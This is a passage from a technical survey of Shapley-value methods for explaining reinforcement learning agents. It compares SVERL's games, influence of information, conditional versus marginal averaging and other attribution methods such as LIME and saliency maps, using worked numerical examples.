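SVERL's rule is a form of conditional averaging, because it draws the hidden features from their distribution given the visible ones. Marginal averaging draws them from their overall distribution, whatever the visible features are. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), these are by far the most common ways of removing features. The two methods give the same results when features are independent, as in the two-lane example, where both give shares of 1.2 and 3.6.

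A model that uses only one of its two inputs shows how they differ:

f(X₁, X₂) = X₁

Suppose a model has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and outputs X₁. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two match nine times in ten. We want to explain the output of 1 when both inputs are 1. The average output is 0.5 when neither input is known and 1 when X₁ is known. Under conditional averaging, knowing only X₂ raises the average to 0.9, because X₁ is then 1 with probability 0.9. X₁ therefore gets a share of 0.3 and X₂ gets 0.2, although the model never uses X₂. Under marginal averaging, knowing only X₂ leaves the average at 0.5, so X₁ gets 0.5 and X₂ gets 0.

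Janzing and colleagues, and Sundararajan and Najmi, object to giving credit to an unused input. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes an additional axiom proposed by Sundararajan and Najmi, Dummy, which gives a feature zero credit if changing it never changes the model's output. Conditional averaging violates this axiom but not Shapley's null-player axiom. X₂ is not a null player in the conditional game, because learning its value moves the average output from 0.5 to 0.9. The dispute is therefore over which characteristic function to use, which Shapley's formula does not determine.

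Frye and colleagues object to marginal averaging because it can evaluate a model on impossible inputs. Suppose X₁ and X₂ always match. Marginal averaging still asks for the output when X₁ is 1 and X₂ is 0, where a trained model has seen no examples and may return anything. Consider a second model:

g(X₁, X₂) = X₁ + 10(X₁ − X₂)

f and g give the same output for every input that can occur. Conditional averaging assigns X₁ and X₂ shares of 0.25 each for both models. Marginal averaging assigns them 0.5 and 0 for f, but 5.5 and −5 for g, because it also averages over inputs that never occur.

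Marginal averaging has exposed a real difference between the two models, but whether that difference matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that marginal and conditional averaging are each meaningful in the right context. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) recommends marginal averaging for a loan applicant who wants to see which features directly raise the chance of getting a loan. Conditional averaging could point the applicant to a feature that is only correlated with the ones the lender uses, and *Shapley Sets* (2023) warns that changing such a feature may not affect the outcome.

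Other users may want to give credit for indirect influence. An auditor, for example, might want to know whether a lender's decisions track a characteristic that the lender's model never receives directly. Kumar and colleagues report that Adler and colleagues count such credit as an advantage, while Merrick and Taly call it paradoxical. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that Aas, Jullum and Løland also favoured conditional averaging for risk management, because marginal averaging can give implausibly large shares to closely correlated features.

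The same choice arises for an agent in the road sign example. Suppose the vehicle's policy is a neural network that reads only the arrow. Marginal averaging pairs "2 miles" with an arrow that points right half the time, so a vehicle that sees only the distance turns at random. The direction gets 5 and the distance gets 0, as for agent A. If a second network read only the distance, the shares would be reversed, even though the vehicle would drive identically under both networks at the two signs that exist. Conditional averaging gives 2.5 to each feature for both networks.

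Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional averaging because it needs no retraining, works for any policy, and gives the closest imitation described above. They also argue that a policy's response to an impossible state, such as a sign that points right and shows 2 miles, has no clear interpretation. The main attraction of marginal averaging is that it guarantees zero credit for unused features, but they give this less weight because learned models usually make some use of every feature.

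This last reason is weaker than the others. A feature that the model barely uses will often have a marginal share near zero, which is informative even if the share is not exactly zero. The argument about impossible states is stronger, but applies only if those states really are impossible. If roadworks might produce a sign that points right and gives 2 miles, an engineer needs to know which part of the sign the network uses, and conditional averaging cannot show this. Beechey and colleagues accept that the choice may depend on the user, and their framework allows either method.

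People also use marginal averaging because it is more convenient. It needs only a sample of past inputs, while conditional averaging needs an estimate of how the hidden features are distributed for every possible set of visible ones. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent versions of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for models built from decision trees, use marginal averaging by default. Earlier researchers who applied the SHAP software to reinforcement learning agents therefore assumed that features were independent, usually without discussing the assumption.

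Users may also find the less realistic methods easier to follow. In a study in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws every hidden feature separately. This variant ignores even the relationships among the hidden features, so it produces more impossible combinations than ordinary marginal averaging. The clarity rating is not evidence that the explanations were accurate.

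### Explaining a prediction instead of a return

Several researchers have applied Shapley values to an agent's value function, which gives the expected return from each state. This seems like a natural way to explain performance, but it explains a forecast. SVERL's prediction game makes the difference explicit. Its characteristic function is the average value over the states compatible with the known features:

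v(C) = Σ Pr(s′ | s\_C) V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the estimated return from s′ for an agent that sees everything. The formula hides features from the forecaster without changing what the agent sees or does, whereas the outcome game hides them from the agent itself.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* demonstrates the difference with a grid of four squares in two rows, with the goal beyond the upper row. The agent starts in the lower row, and moving north is the best action in every square. Each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal adds 10, so the return is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row. An observer who doesn't know the agent's location predicts a return of 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row lowers the prediction to 8, whether or not the observer knows the column. In a lower square, the row therefore gets a share of −0.5 and the column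 gets 0.

But the agent would still move north and earn 8 if the row were hidden from it, so both coordinates get zero in the outcome game.

The reverse happens in the paper's noughts and crosses example, where the agent has to block a winning move by an opponent who never makes a mistake. With optimal play every game ends in a draw, so the forecast is always zero and the prediction game gives every square a share of zero. But if the agent could not see the opponent's two marks, it might fail to block and lose, so the outcome game gives those two squares the largest shares.

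A feature's share can also be positive in one game and negative in the other. The table shows both sets of shares for the two-lane car that goes only if both lanes are clear.

| True state | Probability | Outcome, X | Outcome, Y | Prediction, X | Prediction, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clear | 0.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Only X clear | 0.4 | −0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| Only Y clear | 0.1 | 6 | −2 | −6 | 2 |
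| Both blocked | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Weighted average | | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |

When only X is clear, seeing that Y is blocked lowers the forecast, because the car will not be able to cross, but it also prevents a collision. A developer who read the prediction share of −4.5 as a measure of performance would wrongly conclude that seeing Y had harmed the car in this state.

Beechey and colleagues found a similar reversal in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, where the code is two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is right. This clue leaves two possible codes, while a clue of zero would have left only one. The clue therefore lowers the forecast and gets a large negative share in the prediction game. It gets a large positive share in the outcome game, because the agent needs it to choose a good second guess.

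Beechey and colleagues prove that every feature's prediction shares average to zero over the states the agent visits, which explains the zeros in the last row of the table. The forecasts have the same mean whichever features the observer knows, so no feature can raise them on average. Prediction shares are therefore useful only for particular states or selected groups of states.

In one example from Beechey and colleagues, an agent rolls two dice and can re-roll either or both before the game ends at random. It wins if the dice add up to at least 10. With a 3 and a 6, the 3 gets a share of −0.22 and the 6 gets 0.23, and the best policy is to re-roll the 3. Across all rolls, a die gets a negative share exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. Beechey and colleagues suggest that such shares could help guide an agent's choices, but they have not tested whether the pattern holds in other problems.

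## Explaining one particular action

The value of information measures how much knowing more would help a car waiting at a junction, but it doesn't explain why the car is waiting. Mahmud and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, the influence of information (IoI), which measures how much less likely an agent's past behaviour would have been if the agent had known more.

### Influence in bits

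A behaviour τ is the record of one run: the starting belief, the actions and the observations. Let π be the agent's original policy, and π\_C its policy in SIP's mirror for the features in C. Mahmud and colleagues define

IoI(τ, C) = E[ log P(τ | π) − log P(τ | π\_C) ]

E averages over the states the world may have passed through, because an observer of the run usually doesn't know them. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and each bit halves the probability of the behaviour.

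For any one sequence of states, the probability of the run is a product. It contains the probability that the policy picks each action, the probability that the world moves to each next state, and the probability that the sensors give each observation. The mirror has the same transitions and sensors as the original, so those factors are identical in both terms and cancel in the subtraction. Seeing C adds no new factor, because the state already determines the features' values. Only the choices of action remain:

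IoI(τ, C) = E[ Σₜ log π(aₜ | bₜ) − Σₜ log π\_C(aₜ | βₜ) ]

Here bₜ is the agent's belief at step t, and βₜ is the same belief after the agent learns the values of C. In MY mode, the original π replaces π\_C.

If the informed agent would never take the observed action, the logarithm is infinite. Mahmud and colleagues avoid this in two ways. One is a softmax policy, which takes every action with some probability:

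π(a | b) = exp Q(b, a) ÷ Σ exp Q(b, a′)

where Q(b, a) is the expected return from taking action a now and following the policy afterwards. The other, for an agent that always takes the best action, is to give that action a probability of 1 − ε and divide ε equally among the rest.

Suppose a car has just waited for one step beside two lanes, L1 and L2. The probability of waiting is 0.9 with neither lane revealed, 0.9 with only L1 revealed, 0.45 with only L2 and 0.225 with both. L1 alone has an influence of 0 bits, L2 alone has log₂(0.9/0.45) = 1 bit, and the two together have log₂(0.9/0.225) = 2 bits.

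| Order of revealing | L1 adds | L2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| L1, then L2 | 0 | 2 |
| L2, then L1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The shares add up to the 2 bits for both lanes, as efficiency requires. Mahmud and colleagues' printed version of this property has the empty set where the full set of features should be. The empty set has no influence by their definition, so the shares would always have to add up to zero.

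The figure of 0.45 is an average over what the car might see. For example, the car might wait with probability 0.9 if L2 is busy and 0.225 if it is clear, with each equally likely. The influence is 0 bits in one case and 2 in the other, or 1 on average. The informed car would wait 56% of the time, but the figure is lower because averaging logarithms gives extra weight to small probabilities.

So a positive influence doesn't always mean that the informed agent would take the action less often. If an uninformed car waits half the time, and an informed one waits with probability 0.9 when the lane is busy and 0.1 when it is clear, both wait equally often overall, but the influence is still 0.74 bits. A negative influence at any single step does mean that the informed agent would take the action more often, because the average of the logarithms of its probabilities can never exceed the logarithm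 of their average.

### The link with the value of information

For a softmax policy, influence and value are closely related. Write S(b) for log Σ exp Q(b, a′), using natural logarithms. Then log π(a | b) = Q(b, a) − S(b), and for a single step the definition of influence becomes

IoI = E[ S\_C(β) − S(b) ] − E[ Q\_C(β, a) − Q(b, a) ]

The last term is what the information would be worth to an agent that has to take action a first. Mahmud and colleagues call it QoI. The term before it is almost the ordinary value of information. The sum inside S(b) is at least as large as its largest term and at most |A| times as large, where |A| is the number of actions. S(b) therefore lies between the best expected return V(b) and V(b) + log|A|. The same holds with the information, so the change in S differs from the change in V by at most log|A| in either direction:

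| IoI − (VoI − QoI) | ≤ log|A|

This error can occur at every step, so the limit for a whole run is log|A| times the number of steps. Mahmud and colleagues give the limit without that factor, which is too low in the following example. An agent guesses two coin flips in sequence, gaining 10 for each correct guess and losing 10 for each wrong one, and it guesses heads both times. Knowing a flip's result is worth 10, but it is worth nothing to an agent that must guess heads, so VoI − QoI is 10 per flip. The influence is 9.31 per flip, because the log-probability of guessing heads is −0.69 for the uninformed agent and averages about −10 for the informed one. The gap is therefore 0.69 per flip and 1.39 for both, which exceeds the published limit of log 2, or 0.69.

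Under this formula, information strongly influences an action if it is worth a lot to the agent but little to an agent committed to that action. In the two-lane example, waiting earns 0 whatever the car knows, so QoI is 0, while information about both lanes is worth 4. The influence on waiting is 3.87, or 5.59 bits. In Mahmud and colleagues' driving models, too, the features with the most value tend to have the most influence.

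### Seeking information or playing safe

Mahmud and colleagues use influence to distinguish information-seeking from goal-directed behaviour. A positive influence suggests that the agent was seeking information, because an agent that waits in order to see has less reason to wait once it can see. A negative influence suggests that the action served the agent's goal directly, because the agent would take it even more readily if it had the information.

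The two-lane car is a counterexample. It makes only one decision, so it can't use anything it learns by waiting, yet waiting has an influence of 5.59 bits. The car waits because going is too risky. Control theorists call this "caution", and they use "probing" for acting in order to learn. *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) discusses both in the control of uncertain systems. Both motives can make QoI small compared with VoI. A cautious action may have the same value whatever the agent knows, while a probing action would have supplied much of the information anyway. The sign of the influence therefore can't show which motive the agent has.

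Mahmud and colleagues' own intersection contains a similar case. Turning right there gathers no information, but they expect the car to turn right less often when it can see both lanes for several steps and sometimes goes straight.

Information-seeking can also have a negative influence. Suppose the two-lane car can look at lane Y before it decides, but looking reduces its payoff by 4. Without other information, looking is worth only 3, so the best choice is not to look. If the car learns that X is clear, looking is worth 5 and becomes the best choice. Revealing X therefore makes looking more common, even though its only purpose is to gain information. This can't happen if the agent sees every feature for the rest of the run, because looking would then reduce its payoff without telling it anything new. With full and lasting information, we should expect a positive influence from an action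 taken only to learn, but caution can produce one too.

The individual shares need even more care, because they can depend on how the developer assigns probabilities to actions. The table gives, in bits, the influence on waiting in the two-lane example. The second policy takes the best action with probability 0.9 and treats waiting as the best action when there is a tie.

| Policy | X revealed | Y revealed | Both revealed | Share of X | Share of Y |
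|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.62 | 4.15 | 5.59 | 1.03 | 4.56 |
| Best action with probability 0.9 | 0 | 1.58 | 1.27 | −0.16 | 1.43 |

The second policy depends only on which action is best. A car that knows only that Y is clear will usually go, and learning that X is blocked makes it wait again, so X makes waiting more likely and gets a negative share. The softmax policy also depends on how much better one action is. When both lanes are clear, going beats waiting by 10 rather than 6, and this effect outweighs the other and changes the sign of X's share. A developer who relied on the signs would therefore classify X's role in the same wait differently under the two policies.

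*On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs*, a blog post by Ran Wei, proposes a more direct test. The test compares an action's expected return for an agent that will use its later observations with the return for an agent that must plan without any. The return without observations is the action's pragmatic value, and the difference is its epistemic value. Laouar and colleagues make a similar comparison for each belief rather than each action. For the two-lane car, waiting has an epistemic value of zero, so the test does not count this cautious action as probing.

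Wei tried the test in a small maze. The agent starts between two possible goals and can find out which is the right one only at a spot two squares below. The right goal gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one a penalty of 10. For each of the first two downward moves, the best alternative has the same pragmatic value but less epistemic value, so Wei concludes that the agent moves down purely to learn.

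An action's epistemic value includes everything the agent might learn later, so it doesn't isolate what the action itself reveals. At the start, moving up leaves the agent where it is and reveals nothing. This action still has an epistemic value of 4.1, compared with 4.5 for moving down, because the calculation assumes that the agent will go down on the next step. A developer should therefore compare an action's epistemic value with those of its alternatives.

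In another of Wei's examples, the goal is in one of three corners, and the agent can check a corner only by visiting it. Visiting a corner tells the agent whether the goal is there and also reaches the goal if it is, so the same moves score highly on both values. Wei concludes that the two values are separate dimensions of an action. A single signed number such as IoI cannot represent an action that is high in both.

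### SVERL's behaviour game

IoI concerns information the agent lacked. When an agent acted on features it could see, the behaviour game of Beechey and colleagues divides the probability of the chosen action among those features. Its characteristic function v(C) is the probability of that action in the current state when the agent sees only the features in C. SVERL fills in the hidden features by averaging, as in the outcome game.

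For the vehicle that follows road signs, the table gives the probability of turning right at the first sign. Agent A uses only the direction, while agent B can use either the direction or the distance.

| What the agent sees | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance | 1 | 1 |
| Direction only | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Share of direction** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
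| **Share of distance** | 0 | 0.25 |

For turning left, the shares have the same sizes with the opposite signs, because the two probabilities always add up to 1.

In the outcome game, every share at this sign was zero. Linearity explains how both results can be right. If the vehicle never returns to the same state, its expected return with partial information is the probability of each action times the return that follows it, added over the actions. A feature's outcome share is then its behaviour shares weighted in the same way:

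outcome share of i = Σₐ (behaviour share of i for a) × Q(s, a)

At the first sign, both turns lead to a return of 8, so Agent A's direction feature gets 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 8 = 0. At the second sign, turning left leads to a return of 9 and turning right to −1, so the same feature gets 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × (−1) = 5. A feature can determine an action without affecting the return when the actions it decides between are equally good.

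The first guess in Beechey and colleagues' small game of Mastermind is another such case. Every opening guess is equally good, but the agent always guesses AA. The empty bottom row of the board gets large shares for this guess because it shows that the game has just begun. No feature gets any credit for the return.

The behaviour game can also explain why an agent waits. The two-lane car sees both lanes and goes only if both are clear, so it waits when only X is clear. Its probability of waiting would be 0.6 if it saw neither lane, 0.5 if it saw only X, and 1 if it saw Y, with or without X. The shares are therefore −0.05 for X and 0.45 for Y. The car is waiting because Y is blocked, and seeing that X is clear counts slightly against waiting.

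These shares are differences in probability, whereas IoI uses ratios. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 is small in the behaviour game, but in bits it is as large as a rise from 0.45 to 0.9. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, any exact value has probability zero, so Beechey and colleagues divide the average action instead. The average can hide a choice between opposite actions. If a car swerves left or right depending on where an obstacle is, its average action without that information may be to drive straight ahead.

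### Why this action and not another

A user may want to know why an agent chose one action over a particular alternative. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, answer this with counterfactual Shapley values. They divide the difference in expected return between the best action a\* and another action a:

v(C) = Q\_C(s, a\*) − Q\_C(s, a)

These returns come from a separate policy trained for each set of features C. Because Shapley values are linear, each feature's share of the difference between a\* and a is its share for a\* minus its share for a. In one corner of a small grid where the best move is always to the right, the row and column have shares of 3.2 and 7.8 for moving right, and 3.2 and 5.8 for moving up. The difference is 0 for the row and 2 for the column, which is the coordinate that a move to the right changes.

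Because of the retraining, these shares describe re-optimised agents rather than the one in use. The grid results also come from a version that compares the values of the states each move leads to. In the same corner, moving down is as good as moving up, but the comparison with moving down gives −1.1 to the row and 3.1 to the column because that move leads to a different square. This version also leaves out the reward for the move itself, so its total may not equal the difference in expected return.

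SVERL's behaviour game can explain why an agent prefers one action to another. Subtracting each feature's share for one action from its share for the other divides the difference between the actions' probabilities among the features, without any retraining. Shi and colleagues overlook this when they object that SVERL can't explain such a preference directly.

### How one agent's action affects its teammates

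When several agents act together, an action may make sense only through its effect on the others. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) measures this effect from the agents' policies alone, without rewards. The players in its calculation are agents, not features.

In Selmonaj and colleagues' introductory example, two agents earn a reward only if both reach a target. The first agent steps on a key, which opens a lock and gives the second agent a new path. The second agent now has more options, but it is also more certain what to do, because it puts most of its probability on the open path. They measure certainty as log|A| − H, where |A| is the number of available actions and H is the entropy of the agent's policy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over the actions.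 Certainty is zero if all actions are equally likely and log|A| if the agent is sure to take one of them. A second measure compares what two agents would do in each other's positions.

The agents choose their actions at the same time, but the method processes the actions one by one in a random order. Each agent gets credit for how much its action changes the certainty of the agents later in the order, averaged over orders and time steps. Because fewer agents remain as the method moves through the order, the contributions need not add up to a fixed total, so the method doesn't satisfy the efficiency axiom of the ordinary Shapley value.

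In a foraging game where all the agents had to surround the same apple, one agent's move to the square below it made its teammates more certain of what to do and raised the whole team's expected return. When predators approached in a game of tag, the prey also became more certain, presumably because they had to flee, but their expected return fell. Another agent can therefore increase an agent's certainty by helping it or by threatening it, and a developer needs some knowledge of the task to tell which.

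## Shapley values against other attribution methods

A developer who wants to score an agent's features has several methods to choose from. Mahmud and colleagues mention LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, and they give efficiency as one of their main reasons for choosing the Shapley value. Beechey and colleagues emphasise uniqueness, because no other division satisfies all four axioms. Put together, their argument has three premises:

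- The user wants to divide a total among the features, with nothing left over.
- The characteristic function measures what the user wants to know.
- The shares should satisfy symmetry, linearity and the null-player axiom.

The axioms can justify using the Shapley value once a characteristic function has been chosen, but they don't determine which function to choose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes this point about the theorem behind SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. They showed that, for a given characteristic function, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when its marginal contributions rise.

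Efficiency makes each feature's share a fraction of one total, so a developer can add up the shares of several features without counting any gain twice. Mahmud and colleagues value efficiency because, with the limits on the value of information, it lets them put scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Any average of marginal contributions fits on that scale, even without efficiency, because for a re-optimised agent every marginal contribution lies between zero and the total.

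### Four scores for the same game

Three simpler scores also use marginal contributions. A single-feature score is what a feature is worth to an agent that knows none of the others. A leave-one-out score is what an agent that knows every feature would lose without that one. The Banzhaf value, unlike the Shapley value, gives equal weight to a feature's marginal contribution to every set of the other features.

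Unreliable sensors show how these scores are related. Suppose an engineer adds a working sensor for one feature, and each of the other sensors independently works with probability q. In the two-lane example, a sensor for X adds 1 only if the Y sensor works, so it is worth q on average. A sensor for Y is worth 3 + q on average. Setting q to 0 gives the single-feature scores, 0.5 gives the Banzhaf values, and 1 gives the leave-one-out scores. A feature's Shapley value is its sensor's average worth over all values of q from 0 to 1.

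| Game | Total | Single-feature | Banzhaf | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes X and Y | 4 | 0 and 3 | 0.5 and 3.5 | 1 and 4 | 0.5 and 3.5 |
| Two identical sensors | 4 | 4 each | 2 each | 0 each | 2 each |
| Three features, useful only together | 1 | 0 each | 1/4 each | 1 each | 1/3 each |

All four scores satisfy symmetry, linearity and the null-player axiom, but only the Shapley value always satisfies efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to the total. For the lanes, the single-feature scores add up to less than the total and the leave-one-out scores to more. The Banzhaf values add up to the total when there are two features, but with three features that are useful only together they add up to 3/4 of it.

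A developer could rescale the other scores to match the total. For the lanes, this would turn the leave-one-out scores into 0.8 and 3.2. But the rescaling factor depends on the game, so the rescaled scores are no longer linear. Rescaling also fails for the identical sensors, because no factor can make two zeros add up to 4.

One advantage of the Banzhaf value over the Shapley value is that splitting a feature in two never changes its combined value. Adding an exact copy of lane Y lowered the combined Shapley value of Y and its copy to 3.33, but their Banzhaf values are 1.75 each, which still add up to 3.5. X's Banzhaf value still rises, however, from 0.5 to 0.75. Kumar and colleagues give an example where the Shapley value's dependence on how features are counted matters. If a sensitive characteristic of loan applicants correlates perfectly with a harmless one, two fairness audits of the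 same model could give different Shapley values, depending on whether the auditors count the two characteristics as one feature or two.

### LIME

LIME explains a model's output by approximating the model with a simpler, linear one. It changes the input many times, records the output each time, and fits the linear model to the results, giving more weight to inputs close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the features' attribution scores.

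In the simplest version of LIME, each change hides some features. Suppose an input's weight shrinks by a factor c for every feature hidden, and the fit has no regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients). The scores are then the average marginal contributions from the sensor example, with q = 1/(1 + c). If all inputs have equal weight, c is 1 and LIME gives the Banzhaf values. As c approaches 0, only the smallest changes count and LIME approaches the leave-one-out scores. For the three features that are useful only together, the user's choice of c can therefore move each score anywhere between 1/4 and 1.

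These scores satisfy the same three axioms as the Banzhaf value but not efficiency. With equal weights, the linear model gives the full set of three features a value of 0.5, but the real value is 1. SHAP's weights force the linear model to match the real values of the empty and full sets, which makes its coefficients the Shapley values. So LIME and SHAP can fit the same kind of model to the same data and differ only in the weights.

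### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which parts of an image most affect a model's output. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the maps used for agents into three kinds, which rely on gradients, perturbations or attention. Attention maps show how strongly the agent's network weights each region of the screen. According to the survey, most experiments with saliency maps have used Atari 2600 games.

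Gradient saliency measures how quickly the output changes with a tiny change in each input. In Kumar and colleagues' example, a model multiplies two features with values 1 and 100, and each feature has a Shapley value of 50. The gradient is 100 for the feature with value 1 and 1 for the feature with value 100, because raising the smaller number by one adds 100 to the product. The gradient would be more helpful to a user who wants to know which input to adjust slightly.

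Gradients can miss the effects of larger changes. In the two-lane example, the car's best expected reward stays flat until the probability that both lanes are clear reaches 0.5, and that probability starts at 0.4. The gradient with respect to either lane's probability is therefore zero, although learning about both lanes is worth 4. Gradients are linear and give zero to unused inputs, but they don't add up to the total being divided. Integrated Gradients, a variant, fixes this by summing the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input to the real one. In the multiplication example, with a baseline of zero, it gives each feature 50, as the Shapley value does.

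Perturbation saliency hides or blurs one part of the screen at a time and records how much the agent's output changes. This is a leave-one-out score for information the agent already uses, so it also fails to credit redundant information. If a warning appears in two places, hiding either one alone doesn't change the output, so the method marks both as unimportant. Some versions square the change in output, which also breaks linearity.

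Beechey and colleagues object that these methods lack the Shapley value's guarantees, and that some can give different attributions to models with identical outputs. Plain gradients and perturbations depend only on a model's outputs, so they give the same attributions to models that agree on every input. If the models agree only on inputs that can occur, perturbations can give them different attributions, but so can Shapley values with marginal averaging.

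The survey refers readers to a 2020 analysis by Atrey and colleagues for tests of saliency maps on agents. They changed the state of the game itself and checked whether the agent responded as its saliency map suggested. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall, the maps seemed to show that an agent had learned to aim for a tunnel through the bricks. When the researchers moved the tunnel, the saliency pattern did not reliably move with it. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses about an agent but not for confirming them.

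In 2022, Huber, Limmer and André compared five perturbation methods on four Atari games and found that the best method depended on whether the user wanted to explain the agent's choice of action or its estimate of how good the state was. SVERL separates the same two questions in its behaviour and prediction games. Rachum and colleagues suggest comparing kinds of explanation through user studies that measure how well people perform with each.

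### Is a fair division an explanation?

Kumar and colleagues argue that dividing a payoff fairly does not automatically explain it. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP compares a model's prediction with its average prediction, but the model may not predict that average for any input, so nobody would have expected it.

People also prefer some causes to others. Kumar and colleagues cite Peter Lipton's example of a beetle species that grows long wings if it lives at certain temperatures and has at least one of two mutations. If a beetle has both mutations, the temperature is the better explanation on Lipton's account, because neither mutation was necessary. If long wings count as a payoff of 1, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. The leave-one-out scores are 1 for the temperature and 0 for each mutation, which matches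 Lipton's preference more closely.

Kumar and colleagues report a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

The objection about comparisons is weaker for the value of information, which compares the agent as it is now with the same agent when it knows more. A developer might care about both situations, and asking how much each feature contributes to the gain already means asking how to divide a total. The objection is stronger against SVERL's outcome game, because its baseline is an agent that sees nothing in the current state, a situation that may never occur. The objection about selecting causes applies to both, because the Shapley value averages over every order of revealing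 the features, even if the user cares about only one order.

### Predicting how a model responds to small changes

Suppose x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and consider these two models:

f(x) = 2x

h(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

The models f and h both have an average output of 0, and both output 2 when x is 1. Since x is the only feature, its Shapley value is 2 in both models. But raising x slightly above 1 increases f and decreases h. Kumar and colleagues use h to show that a feature can have a positive Shapley value even when increasing the feature would lower the output.

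*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result for any attribution method that satisfies completeness, the paper's name for efficiency, and a form of linearity. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions.

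In the worst case, a user who relies only on such an attribution to decide between two hypotheses about how the output changes near an input does no better than guessing. Their chance of correctly detecting a behaviour is no higher than their chance of a false alarm. The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution, because differences in their behaviour far from the input offset the differences near it. The proof requires a family of models that can represent simple piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks can.

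Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used each method's attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

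They recommend running the model on many nearby inputs instead. For a model with ten features whose output cannot change too steeply, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases where a 5% change in a feature moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms.

The simpler methods have limits too. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the prediction. They prove that gradients are not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP is not informative if it could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative if the user knows the model's slopes and curvature are small, and SHAP becomes informative if the user knows the tree is shallow.

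The Shapley division of the value of information measures what an agent would gain by learning a feature's true value. It does not predict how the agent responds to small changes, so none of this shows that the division is wrong. The theorem also requires features that can take more than a few values, so it does not cover lanes that are either clear or blocked. But the warning applies to anyone who uses SVERL's behaviour shares for speed or distance to predict what a car would do if another vehicle were slightly closer. It would be better to change the distance and run the policy.

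### Credit for irrelevant features

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their colleagues have argued in a series of papers that Shapley values can rank features in the wrong order. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features, A and B, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If A is 1, the model outputs 1 whatever B is. If A is 0, it outputs 1.5 when B is 1 and −0.5 when B is 0.

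Suppose both features are 1, so the output is 1. The average output is 0.75 if we know neither feature, 1 if we know A, 1.25 if we know B, and 1 if we know both. A therefore adds 0.25 when it comes first and −0.25 when it comes second, for a Shapley value of 0. B adds 0.5 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, for a Shapley value of 0.25. Yet when A is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of B.

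Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output. By this definition, A is relevant and B is not. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant feature can have the largest score.

The authors have changed their view of the cause. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls the use of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed" and suggests that the calculation includes sets of features it should leave out. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps Shapley's formula but changes the characteristic function, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the choice of that function. For example, if the function gives a set of features a value of 1 when the set guarantees the output and 0 when it doesn't, A's Shapley value is 1 and B's is 0.

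The original objection applies directly to SVERL's behaviour game, which also averages a model's output over hidden features. When only lane X is clear, the fixed-policy car waits because Y is blocked, which is enough to guarantee waiting. X is therefore irrelevant by Létoffé and colleagues' definition, but its behaviour share is −0.05, because seeing that X is clear counts slightly against waiting. A developer who wants to know which features were sufficient for the action should use the other characteristic function.

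For a re-optimised agent, the value of information cannot produce a misleading zero like A's, because there are no negative marginal contributions to cancel the positive ones. A feature that doesn't affect the reward can still get credit if it carries information about one that does, as a copy of lane Y would. This credit is appropriate when the question is what the agent would benefit from knowing.

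### Interactions behind a single number

A Shapley value combines what a feature is worth alone with what it adds to others, so very different games can have the same shares. In each of these games, X gets 0.5 and Y gets 3.5:

| Relationship | X alone | Y alone | Both | Both minus the separate values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Independent contributions | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 0 |
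| Substitutes | 1 | 4 | 4 | −1 |

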